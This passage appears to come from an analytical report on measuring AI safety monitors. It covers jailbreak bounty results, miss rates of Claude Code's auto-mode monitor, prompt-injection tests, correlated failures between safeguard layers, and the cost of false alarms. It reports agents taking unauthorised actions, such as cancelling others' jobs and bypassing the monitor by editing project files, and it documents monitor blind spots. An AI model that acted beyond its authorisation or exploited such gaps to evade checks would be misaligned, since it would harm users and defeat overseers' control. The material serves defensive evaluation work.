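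The campaigns also differed. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with the grading checklists. The monitored model changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Attackers with better information probably find more, which would make the newer systems look weaker than they are.

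The time each attack took is even harder to compare. On the oldest system, four of the 13 attacks worked on all eight questions, and their inventors reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The exchange classifier had one such attack, which took 100 hours. Bounty hunters found no such attack against the cascade or the newest system, but they did find serious vulnerabilities in both. Those in the cascade took an average of 33 hours each, and the only one in the newest system took 30. Participants spent an estimated total of 1,736 hours on the newest system.

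Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, attacks that work on most or all of the questions in a field, for the cascade that no bounty hunter had fully beaten. Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced what it believes is the first fully automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

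Safeguards can still delay attackers. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the institute's testers broke every system they tried, but that the time they needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. These times are not directly comparable with the bounty hours, because the testers were specialists and the bounty participants were whoever chose to take part.

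Outsiders' claims to have beaten a monitor also need checking. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that a researcher claimed in June 2026 to have got past Fable 5's classifiers. Anthropic, which was judging its own product, replied that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Such disputes are a good reason to set a checklist beforehand for what counts as a harmful answer, as the bounty programme did.

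The refusal rates in the table include correct refusals, so they are not false-alarm rates. The new paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic's earlier publication gave for the first 2025 system. A newer build of the same design had a rate of 0.073%, which is a fairer comparison and makes the improvement much smaller. The newest system also refuses slightly more than the cascade did.

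These tests cover the classifier under good conditions. In the same work, Anthropic found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through even when nothing was wrong with the classifier.

### What a jailbreak costs the attacker

A jailbreak that gets past a monitor may still produce a poor answer. Cunningham and colleagues took two attacks of the kind that had defeated the older classifiers and applied them to GPQA Diamond, a set of harmless but very hard multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4's score fell from its normal 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other.

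Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% on average. The first attack left the model only a little better than that, while the second preserved about half of its advantage over guessing. Someone who needs correct instructions for a dangerous procedure might get little help from the first jailbreak but a good deal from the second. The researchers expect that attackers can find methods that damage the model's abilities less, so operators should not count on this loss as a layer of defence.

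The loss also does little to protect against harmful actions. A model that has become much worse at chemistry can still delete a database.

### Anthropic's figures for auto mode

Anthropic tested both stages of Claude Code's monitor on three sets of actions. The first two, real traffic and real oversteps, show the trade-off between false alarms and misses. The third is 1,000 artificial attempts, many of them disguised, to send private data to outsiders.

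| | Harmless real actions stopped (of 10,000) | Real oversteps missed (of 52) | Artificial data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is nine misses out of 52, so its 95% interval is wide, roughly 9% to 30%. The 6.6% is presumably an average over several runs, because no whole number of actions out of 52 gives that figure. The interval for the data leaks is much narrower, about 4% to 7%, but Anthropic invented those cases.

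Few real oversteps are available for testing because somebody has to notice them first. Anthropic's 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it. Oversteps that nobody noticed are missing from the set, and they are probably subtler. If so, the true miss rate may be higher than 17%, and a larger sample collected the same way would not correct the bias.

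Apollo Research, as an outside tester, then spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to test the monitor. The attacks covered general failures, data leaks and threats to safety. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the monitor, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic never saw. On these, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

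The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic's figures both cover the shared and held-out attacks combined, so some of the improvement may come from attacks that Anthropic had studied. If the old version also missed 12% of the held-out attacks, the other figures imply that the new one misses just under 8% of them, and most of the improvement would remain. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

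Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that allow the company to use their data. It had a model grade the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

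This comparison is suggestive, but it may reflect which sessions were flagged and which users chose each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety system flagged 100 manual sessions, six of them harmful, and 400 auto-mode sessions, ten of them harmful. The harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6% for manual approval and 2.5% for auto mode, even though auto mode had more harmful sessions. Anthropic does not report how many sessions of each kind the system flagged, so readers cannot rule this out. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approve each action by hand may do so because their work is risky.

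### Tests with hostile instructions

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to run a prompt injection test. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as a data leak or a fraudulent payment. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

However, the zero is almost entirely due to the models themselves, which left the monitor very little to stop. Without the monitor, the attacks succeeded against the Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, or about two times in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720.

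The results for OpenAI's Codex are better evidence of what a monitor adds. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time (137 successes) when the agent had full access to the machine and 5.83% of the time (42 successes) with automatic review. Review therefore seems to have prevented about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Part of the drop may be due to a sandbox, since Codex's reviewer normally works alongside one. Anthropic paid for this test of a competitor's product, and OpenAI released a newer version of the reviewer shortly before the results came out.

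Zero successes in 720 attempts is weaker evidence than it appears. The attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario resemble each other. Even if the 72 scenarios were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Trajectory Labs also tuned its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, while a determined attacker would tune them against the system in use.

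The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* (2026) reports that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, built an attack for Opus 5 in auto mode that succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs, across three sets of five. This shows that a system with a perfect score on the commissioned test still had a weakness, though fifteen runs of a single line of attack cannot show how common such weaknesses are. In Rehberger's paraphrase, Anthropic replied that auto mode is for convenience and that its "best-effort classifier" does not guarantee security.

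Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, had asked for more independent confirmation when Anthropic published its results in August. He agreed that auto mode beats asking people to approve everything, but noted that even in Anthropic's comparison with paid testers, the monitor let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

### A test built around vague requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable result for auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests, none involving an attacker, for four routine chores: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting faulty services and clearing out stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many items they might cover and how much damage a mistake could do.

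Fixed rules determined what each request authorised. For example, if a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", the agent is allowed to cancel that user's job but not a colleague's job with almost the same name. The researchers gave the requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode and recorded 253 actions that changed something. Another Claude model labelled each action as authorised or not, and a person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44.

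| | Unauthorised actions | Missed | Miss rate | Authorised actions | Blocked | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 111 | 22 | 19.8% |
| Actions the classifier checked | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 69 | 22 | 31.9% |
| File edits it never checked | 51 | 51 | 100% | 42 | 0 | 0% |

The last row follows from auto mode's rule that edits inside the project folder skip the monitor. In this test, the folder also contained files that recorded the state of the jobs and the stored data. When the agent could not find the usual command for a chore, it edited those files directly, so 93 of the 253 actions never reached the monitor.

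This gap may be wider in the test than in ordinary work, because the researchers had replaced the normal commands with stand-ins, and editing a file in a project folder would not cancel a job on most real clusters. But some teams control live systems through such files, and for them undoing an edit may come too late.

The classifier also missed more unauthorised actions when the request named a single target (94.4%) than when it covered a wide range (77.6%). Ji and colleagues suspect that it treats large batches as risky without really establishing whether each item belongs to the user, though they caution that the mix of tasks explains part of the difference. On riskier systems, it blocked more actions, whether authorised or not, and its false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

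Over whole tasks, auto mode helped slightly. The agent finished 32.8% of requests safely with it and 29.7% without any permission checks. Nearly all the gain came on requests that involved restarting services, where the share rose from 43.8% to 59.4%.

### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

The results differ partly because Anthropic's 17% covers only actions the classifier judged, while the 81% also counts edits it never received. Excluding those edits lowers the 81% to 70.3%, which accounts for about 11 of the 64 percentage points between the two results.

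Most of the rest probably comes from the mix of cases. A miss rate is an average over different kinds of harmful action:

overall miss rate = sum over all kinds of (share of cases of that kind × miss rate for that kind)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a monitor misses 10% of blatant oversteps and 75% of those that depend on exactly what the user agreed to. If one test case in ten is of the second kind, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 75% = 16.5%. If 95% are of the second kind, it is about 72%. Two testers could therefore get both results from the same monitor without either making a mistake.

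Ji and colleagues deliberately built their stress test almost entirely from questions about the user's consent. They placed authorised and unauthorised items side by side, often with similar names. The monitor often cannot find out who owns a job because it does not read the results of the agent's lookups. Anthropic had already found that most of the misses it examined came from misjudging the user's consent. Because the stress test concentrates on consent, it magnifies a weakness that was present in the 52 real cases.

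The two teams also set different standards for harm. Under the fixed rules, cancelling one wrong job on a low-risk test system counts as much as deleting shared production data. Anthropic included only cases that an employee had refused or a later check had flagged, which probably left out many trivial oversteps.

Ji and colleagues say that their figure does not contradict Anthropic's and should not be used as an estimate for ordinary traffic. An operator can use both figures as a rough guide to how much the wording of requests matters. A programmer who names the exact branch to delete gives the monitor something to check the command against. Telling a support agent to "sort out her recent orders" gives the monitor much less, and may be closer to the stress test. Anthropic has also changed the monitor since the test in April 2026, so the present version might do better.

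### When the command hides the harm

Some failures come from missing information and have little to do with consent. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile. The agent runs the project's own cleaning command. In one project that command deletes only the build files, but in another it deletes the source code and its history. A monitor that reads only the request and the command receives the same text in both cases.

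In tests on 682 ordinary development tasks with a hidden danger, 19.7% ended in harm without any approval step, compared with 14.8% under auto mode. On 102 tasks where a harmless-looking tool destroys a file, the rate fell from 71.6% to 62.7%. The second drop amounts to nine tasks and could be due to chance.

These numbers are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product, because Wu and colleagues replaced Anthropic's classifier model with GPT-5.6 Luna and used a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent. The runs without approval also used different agent software from the runs in Claude Code, so the monitor may not explain all of the difference between their results.

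The paper's other comparison is cleaner because it kept the agent and the approving model the same. It replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with the paper's own system, Caper, which first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace. Caper then gives the approving model a short report of what changed, which private files the command read and what it tried to send out. If the model refuses, the software restores the workspace. Harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second.

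To test whether a stricter monitor would have been enough, the researchers made a safe twin of each of the 102 tasks, with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The approving model prevented much of the harm when it had the session record but no report of effects, but it also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of them and stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. Lowering the threshold of a text-only monitor would therefore have been a poor substitute for giving it the missing information.

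Wu and colleagues designed both the system and the second set of tasks, so the two naturally suit each other. Neither set of tasks includes an attacker who knows about the trial run and plans around it. The method also depends on keeping the trial run isolated, because restoring a folder cannot undo an email that has already been sent. It would suit a programming agent better than the furniture shop's support agent, which mostly sends things out.

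### The gap between developers' and outsiders' figures

Independent testers tend to report worse results than developers, partly because they look for failures. Ji and colleagues chose ambiguous requests, Wu and colleagues hid the harm from the monitor, and Rehberger kept adjusting to the target. Those choices are reasonable for finding weaknesses, but the resulting miss rates are a poor guide to how monitors perform in ordinary use. Developers can measure ordinary traffic, but they also decide which cases to test and which results to publish, and users have to trust them on both.

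Some testers have access to a company's systems but are not its employees. A staff member at METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking some of the monitors that Anthropic uses on its own agents (METR, 2026). He found several new vulnerabilities, some of which have since been patched. METR concluded that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. The exercise is a useful check on those claims, but it produced no miss rate that an operator could compare with 17% or 81%.

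Apollo Research had similar access to auto mode, but only Anthropic's article reports the miss rates from Apollo's test. Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the methods and several open design questions. One is whether a monitor should step in when an agent makes a risky change or only when somebody runs or publishes it. The choice affects the score, because an unsafe edit that the monitor lets through counts as a miss under the first rule, but under the second it counts only if the monitor also lets the later step through.

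## How much does a second layer add if the layers fail together?

Most of the tests so far measured a monitor by itself. An operator who already has other layers needs to know what share of harmful cases gets past every layer. Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives that share only if the layers fail independently, and often they do not.

### The joint-miss formula

Suppose layers A and B check the same harmful cases. Let M1 be 1 when layer A misses a case and 0 when A catches it, and let M2 be the same indicator for layer B. The averages of M1 and M2 are the layers' miss rates, p1 and p2. The product M1·M2 is 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the joint-miss rate, J.

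The covariance of M1 and M2, a standard measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

covariance = J − p1·p2

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the error correlation, ρ. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Putting that in and solving for J gives

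J = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1))·√(p2(1−p2))

The first term is the rate at which both layers would miss a case if they failed independently, and the second is the increase that comes from failing on the same cases. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) derives the formula this way and uses error rates of 10% and 5% as its example. The table applies the formula to 1,000 harmful cases, of which layer A misses 100 and layer B misses 50.

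| Error correlation | Cases both layers miss | Share of A's misses that B also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 12 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 38 | 38% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 50 | 50% |

The joint misses cannot exceed the misses of the better layer, so the last row stops at 50. For the same reason, the correlation cannot reach 1 when the two miss rates differ. Its maximum falls as the miss rates move further apart, so a correlation can look negligible even when the weaker layer misses almost everything the better layer misses.

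At a correlation of 0.3, about 2.5% of harmful cases get past both layers. This is five times the 0.5% we would get by multiplying the two layers' miss rates, so a safety case built on the 0.5% figure would be badly wrong. But layer B alone would miss twice as many cases, so adding the weaker layer is still useful.

### Blocking on one objection or on two

The joint-miss rate applies to a stack that blocks a case when either layer flags it. An operator could instead block only the cases that both layers flag. Let f1 and f2 be the layers' false-alarm rates, and let F be the share of harmless cases that both flag. The same formula gives F, with false alarms in place of misses.

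- If either objection blocks, the miss rate is J and the false-alarm rate is f1 + f2 − F.
- If only two objections block, the miss rate is p1 + p2 − J and the false-alarm rate is F.

Suppose layer A has a false-alarm rate of 2% and layer B has one of 1%.

| Rule | Misses, independent | Misses, correlation 0.3 | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either objection blocks | 0.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
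| Only two objections block | 14.5% | 12.5% | 0.02% | 0.4% |

If a system blocks an action only when both layers flag it, it misses more than either layer would alone. Claude Code's two-stage monitor works this way. Defence in depth requires blocking when either layer flags an action, but then the false alarms from both layers add up. Correlation between the layers reduces that total slightly, because two layers that wrongly flag the same harmless action block it only once.

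Adding more layers can make a system refuse many harmless prompts. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven jailbreak defences around a small open model, any one of which could trigger a refusal. They predicted from the layers' separate results that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%.

### What a person and a monitor add to each other

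Anthropic has published enough figures from one experiment to show how much two real layers, human approval and auto mode's monitor, add to each other. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a special environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with the monitor's decisions on the same commands.

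The testers blocked 143 of the commands and the monitor blocked 937. Anthropic also reports that the monitor blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that the monitor allowed, so both blocked the same 137 commands.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Monitor allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

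If an objection from either the tester or the monitor had been enough to block a command, 110 commands would have got through. How much the second layer adds depends on which layer was already there. Adding the monitor to the tester cuts the misses from 910 to 110, while adding the tester to the monitor cuts them only from 116 to 110.

The testers added so little mainly because they caught only 13.6% of the prompts overall. If their misses had been independent of the monitor's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 prompts it missed, but they caught six. A shortfall that large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred, provided the 1,053 prompts count as separate trials. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, and heavy repetition would weaken that result. Still, the commands the monitor missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too. The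 correlation between the two sets of errors is only 0.09, but the maximum possible with miss rates of 86% and 11% is 0.14.

The testers' block rate for dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. A person at the end of a long day would probably add even less than the table suggests.

The experiment has two relevant limits. It contained only dangerous commands, so a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers also had nothing at stake, because the code was not theirs. Someone changing their own company's live database may read more carefully, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to such systems themselves. A reviewer who caught half of the monitor's misses would cut them from 116 to 58. It therefore makes more sense to ask people to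 review a few important actions than to approve everything.

### Why separately built checks fail on the same cases

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In the 1980s, some advocated N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the answer most of the programs give. The method's expected benefit depended on the assumption that programs written independently fail independently.

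In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with a trusted version's.

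Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some inputs eight of them failed at once. When the researchers asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed the experiment.

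*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) explains that later theory attributed joint failures to the inputs, some of which are hard for everyone. In an invented example, 90% of harmful cases are easy and each of two monitors misses 1% of them, while 10% are hard and each monitor misses half. Within each group, the monitors fail independently. Each monitor then misses 5.9% of all cases. Multiplying the two rates predicts that both monitors will miss 0.35% of cases, but the true figure is 2.5%, about seven times as high, even though neither monitor copied the other. Nearly all of these joint misses come from the hard cases.

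Alotaibi and Ahmed found something similar in their jailbreak tests. Six of their seven defences tended to fail on the same harmful requests, but how easily each request succeeded with no defence in place accounted for 71% of that association. If shared difficulty is the main cause, buying a second monitor from another company won't remove it.

Sometimes layers fail together simply because they rely on the same source. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* describes a satellite catalogue with two checks that imported the same table of definitions. When a definition was wrong, both checks made the same error, and no input could have made them disagree about it. Going back to the original documentation revealed the errors. Two monitors that apply the same written policy face the same risk wherever the policy is mistaken.

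Redundancy can still help when failures overlap this much. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. At least two of the 48 accepted programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many had the same geometrical mistake, even across different programming languages and models from different companies. Yet majority voting, averaged over every possible group of three programs, reduced failures per million inputs from 387 to 131.

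That drop somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program accounted for 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures. Without it, the average was about 173. Voting is good at overriding an outlier but much less good at correcting a mistake that most of the voters share. It also differs from the rule in a safety stack, where a flag from any one layer is enough to act on.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

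*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. They then had AI judges mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. In one case, a judge rated a small model from its own family at 71% and a more capable model from another family at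 67%.

These results are a reason for caution about using one model to check another, but they don't measure how often monitors fail together. The 60% is how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. If two monitors can only allow or block, they always give the same wrong answer when both miss something harmful. Most of the tests also used exam questions rather than harmful actions.

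In a test closer to monitoring, Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge whether the same claims were true. They tested 15 open models from five families and counted the false claims that both models in a pair accepted. Most of their comparisons used probes.

Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation but barely changed the share of false claims that both models accepted. With one type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 and that share fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator's choice of specific models matters more than whether they come from different families.

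This follows from the formula because these probes were wrong on roughly a fifth of the claims, and at such high error rates about half of the joint errors come from the first term, p1·p2, which shrinks with better accuracy but does not change with diversity. The same reasoning suggests that diversity removes a larger share of joint errors when the monitors are accurate. For two monitors that each miss 5%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut joint misses by a quarter, from 2.0% to 1.5%.

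### Layers that work in different ways

Using a monitor from a different company adds modest diversity, but using a layer that works from different evidence adds more.

Cunningham and colleagues tested this when they designed Anthropic's combination of probe and text classifier. On about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, the scores of the probe and the text classifier were less closely related than the scores of two text classifiers. Combining the probe with the small text classifier let the fewest attacks through, fewer even than a pair of text classifiers that cost more to run. The researchers chose the best weighting for each pair on the same data they used for the comparison, so all the combinations probably look a little better than they are.

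The benefit seems to come from the mixture rather than from the probes themselves. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, the errors of two probes were at least as correlated (0.28) as those of two models' text answers (0.25). The probes shared fewer errors, but only because they were more accurate.

Ordinary rules differ even more from a language model. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested four language-model monitors and a set of 174 text patterns, which uses no model, on 560 harmful agent actions.

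| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 cases) |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 cases) |

Adding the second language model halved the first one's misses, while adding the rules cut them by almost nine tenths, even though the rules were slightly worse on their own. The two language models in the table came from the same company, but where the records were good enough to compare companies, the misses of monitors from different companies overlapped nearly as much.

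Yang notes that the data show no correlation between rules and models, which is weaker than showing that they are independent. The rules also had an advantage, because their developers had patched them after some of the test cases exposed gaps. The rules missed 53% of 87 harmful actions in areas they were not written for, such as cloud permissions. Even if two layers fail independently, one with that miss rate lets through about half of the harmful actions the other layer misses.

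### Removing one gate at a time

Another way to find out what a layer adds is to remove it. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a team of AI agents in which one model plans, others look things up, and a last one writes the answer. The system puts a gate at each of six points where text passes between the agents, and every gate compares the text with the same list of 20 attack phrases.

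The researchers attacked the system through the user's request, 30 times in each configuration, and removed the gates one by one.

| Configuration | Attack success with Qwen | Attack success with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| All six gates | 3% | 10% |
| Without the input gate | 73% | 77% |
| Without any one of the other five | 3% | 10% |

The system had six layers of defence, but on these two small open models the input gate provided nearly all the protection against this attack. Removing any other gate made no difference.

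The other gates are still useful, because each checks a different point where an attack can enter. When the attack arrived in the result of a tool, the gate at that point blocked all 30 attempts on every model tested. Removing a layer to see what it contributes, which researchers call an ablation, measures its value only against the attacks in the test. The phrase list that the gates share is a deeper weakness. When the researchers adapted their attacks to it, 60% succeeded against Qwen and 57% against Llama with all the gates in place, about as many as with no gates.

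The same experiments show that counting the attacks a layer blocks can be misleading. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues recorded what stopped each of 90 attacks that came through tools and memory. With GPT-5 and no gates, the cloud provider's filter stopped 54 and the model itself handled the other 36. With the gates on, they blocked 32, the filter stopped 22 and the model again handled 36. No attack succeeded in either case, so the gates prevented no harm. With Qwen, the gates blocked all 90, but the model would have handled 84 of those unaided, so the gates added protection against only six.

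The gates might still be worth keeping on GPT-5, because the developer does not control the provider's filter and may lose it if the application moves to another model or cloud. The gates would then matter for attacks the new model did not handle by itself.

### The argument from shared failure modes

Dung and Mai apply the same worry to AI safety as a whole. They take seven techniques for making models safe and ask which of seven general conditions would defeat each one. The conditions include a sudden jump in capability and a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. In their table, the cheap techniques that fit how companies now build models, such as training on ratings from humans or from another model, share almost all of their weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable if a model generalizes dangerously from its safety training to new situations.

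Dung and Mai conclude that the risk of catastrophe is higher than one would expect from the number of techniques. They also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual conditions to a more reliable one that fails along with the rest. Yang's results support that advice on a small scale, since the rules were worse than the language model but combined better with it.

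The analysis is weaker evidence about monitors. It covers ways of training and designing models and deliberately leaves monitoring out, which the authors consider promising partly because it is so different from those techniques. The entries in the table are also judgments rather than measurements, and the authors call them exploratory. Two techniques share a weakness if each has some chance of failing under the same condition, but they may still fail on different occasions when that condition holds, as the two monitors in the invented example did on the hard cases.

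A second layer also helps when the layers' failures are partly correlated. Alotaibi and Ahmed, who found little sign of useful diversity in their own stack, point out that a second layer reduces harm whenever it blocks anything the first lets through. In the formula, the gain disappears only when the other layer also misses everything the better layer misses. Dung and Mai's example of ten layers that coincide perfectly is this extreme case, and none of the measurements above reaches it. The testers came close, catching only six of the monitor's 116 misses.

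The sceptics are right that nobody should multiply miss rates without evidence that the layers fail independently. But it does not follow that a monitor adds nothing. In most of these experiments, a competent second layer caught at least half of what the first missed. Whether that gain is worth having depends on its size and cost.

### What an operator should measure

The useful figure for any layer is the number of harmful cases that every other layer misses and this one catches. As a share of all harmful cases, it is

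added catch rate = (share missed by all the other layers) − (share missed by all layers including this one)

In Anthropic's study, this was 76% for the monitor (800 of 1,053) and 0.6% for the testers (6 of 1,053).

A layer's own miss rate is a poor measure of how much it adds to other layers. Yang cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth by adding rules for cloud systems, but the new rules caught nothing that all three language-model monitors had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns did catch a few such cases, even though it missed 86% of harmful actions when used alone.

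In normal operation the layers run in sequence, so when the input check rejects a message, the operator can't tell whether the monitor would have flagged the output that would have followed. To measure how much the monitor adds, the operator needs a test that runs every layer on every case, even after another layer has flagged it.

The operator also has to decide whether referring an action to a human counts as catching it. One of Yang's monitors referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions for human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they do not. The lower figure is right only where a reviewer is available and would stop the action.

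Cases that every layer misses are rare, so the test set has to be large or well chosen. If the furniture shop's other layers miss ten of 100 harmful test cases and the monitor catches eight of those ten, its true catch rate on such cases could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Collecting more cases that got past the other layers would narrow this range much faster than adding cases at random.

A further difficulty is that live traffic is unlabelled. Gorbett and colleagues suggest a partial check that needs no labels, in which two models are asked about both a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. On three of their datasets, this check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text answers, but it cannot detect cases where both models are consistently wrong.

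A fixed test reveals little about how well the layers would stop an attacker who searches for cases that every layer misses. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, the only strong layer let 3% of attacks succeed under one method of attack and 19% under another. Wherever there was enough data to compare, their estimates from testing layers one at a time also overestimated how well the assembled stack would perform. Operators who expect deliberate attacks should have somebody attack the whole stack in addition to running fixed tests.

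An added catch of zero is not always a reason to remove a layer. Two identical monitors would each score zero, because each catches exactly what the other catches. An operator could remove either one without letting anything more through, but removing both because of their scores would let through everything they had been catching. The score applies only to the stack in which it was measured, so the operator needs to measure it again whenever another layer changes.

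## What do false alarms cost?

Every monitor an operator adds will also stop some harmless actions. Because harmful actions are rare, these false alarms can far outnumber the harmful actions caught, even when the monitor is accurate.

### Why most alarms are false

Security engineers met this problem in intrusion detection systems, programs that search a network's logs for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagines a small office network that writes a million log records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, or 20 records in total. If a detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000, it still raises about ten false alarms a day, and a third of its alarms are false. If it wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, only 2% of its alarms are real.

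People tend to judge an alarm by the accuracy of the detector and forget the base rate, which is how common the thing is to begin with. This mistake is the base-rate fallacy. Bayes' theorem gives the correct figure:

share of alarms that are real = b(1 − m) ÷ [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

Here b is the share of actions that are harmful, m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

Anthropic measured a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate for Claude Code's auto mode. If 100 of a million checked actions were harmful, a monitor with these rates would catch 83 of them. It would also stop about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless actions, so only about 2% of the actions it stopped would be harmful. The table shows what happens if harmful actions are ten times rarer or ten times more common.

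| Harmful actions per million | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 8 | about 2 | about 4,000 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | about 4,000 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 170 | about 4,000 | 17% |

Catching more of the harmful actions barely changes the share of alarms that are real, shown in the last column. With 100 harmful actions per million, a monitor that caught all of them would raise that share from 2% to 2.4%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, or one in 12,000 harmless actions.

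The stress test by Ji and colleagues is an example of the opposite case. More than half of the actions in it were unauthorised, and 27 of the classifier's 49 blocks (55%) were correct, even though it wrongly stopped about a third of the authorised actions it checked.

An alarm that is usually false can still be informative. In the middle row, an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful before the monitor checks it, and a 1 in 49 chance if the monitor flags it. If the monitor doesn't flag it, the chance falls to about 1 in 59,000.

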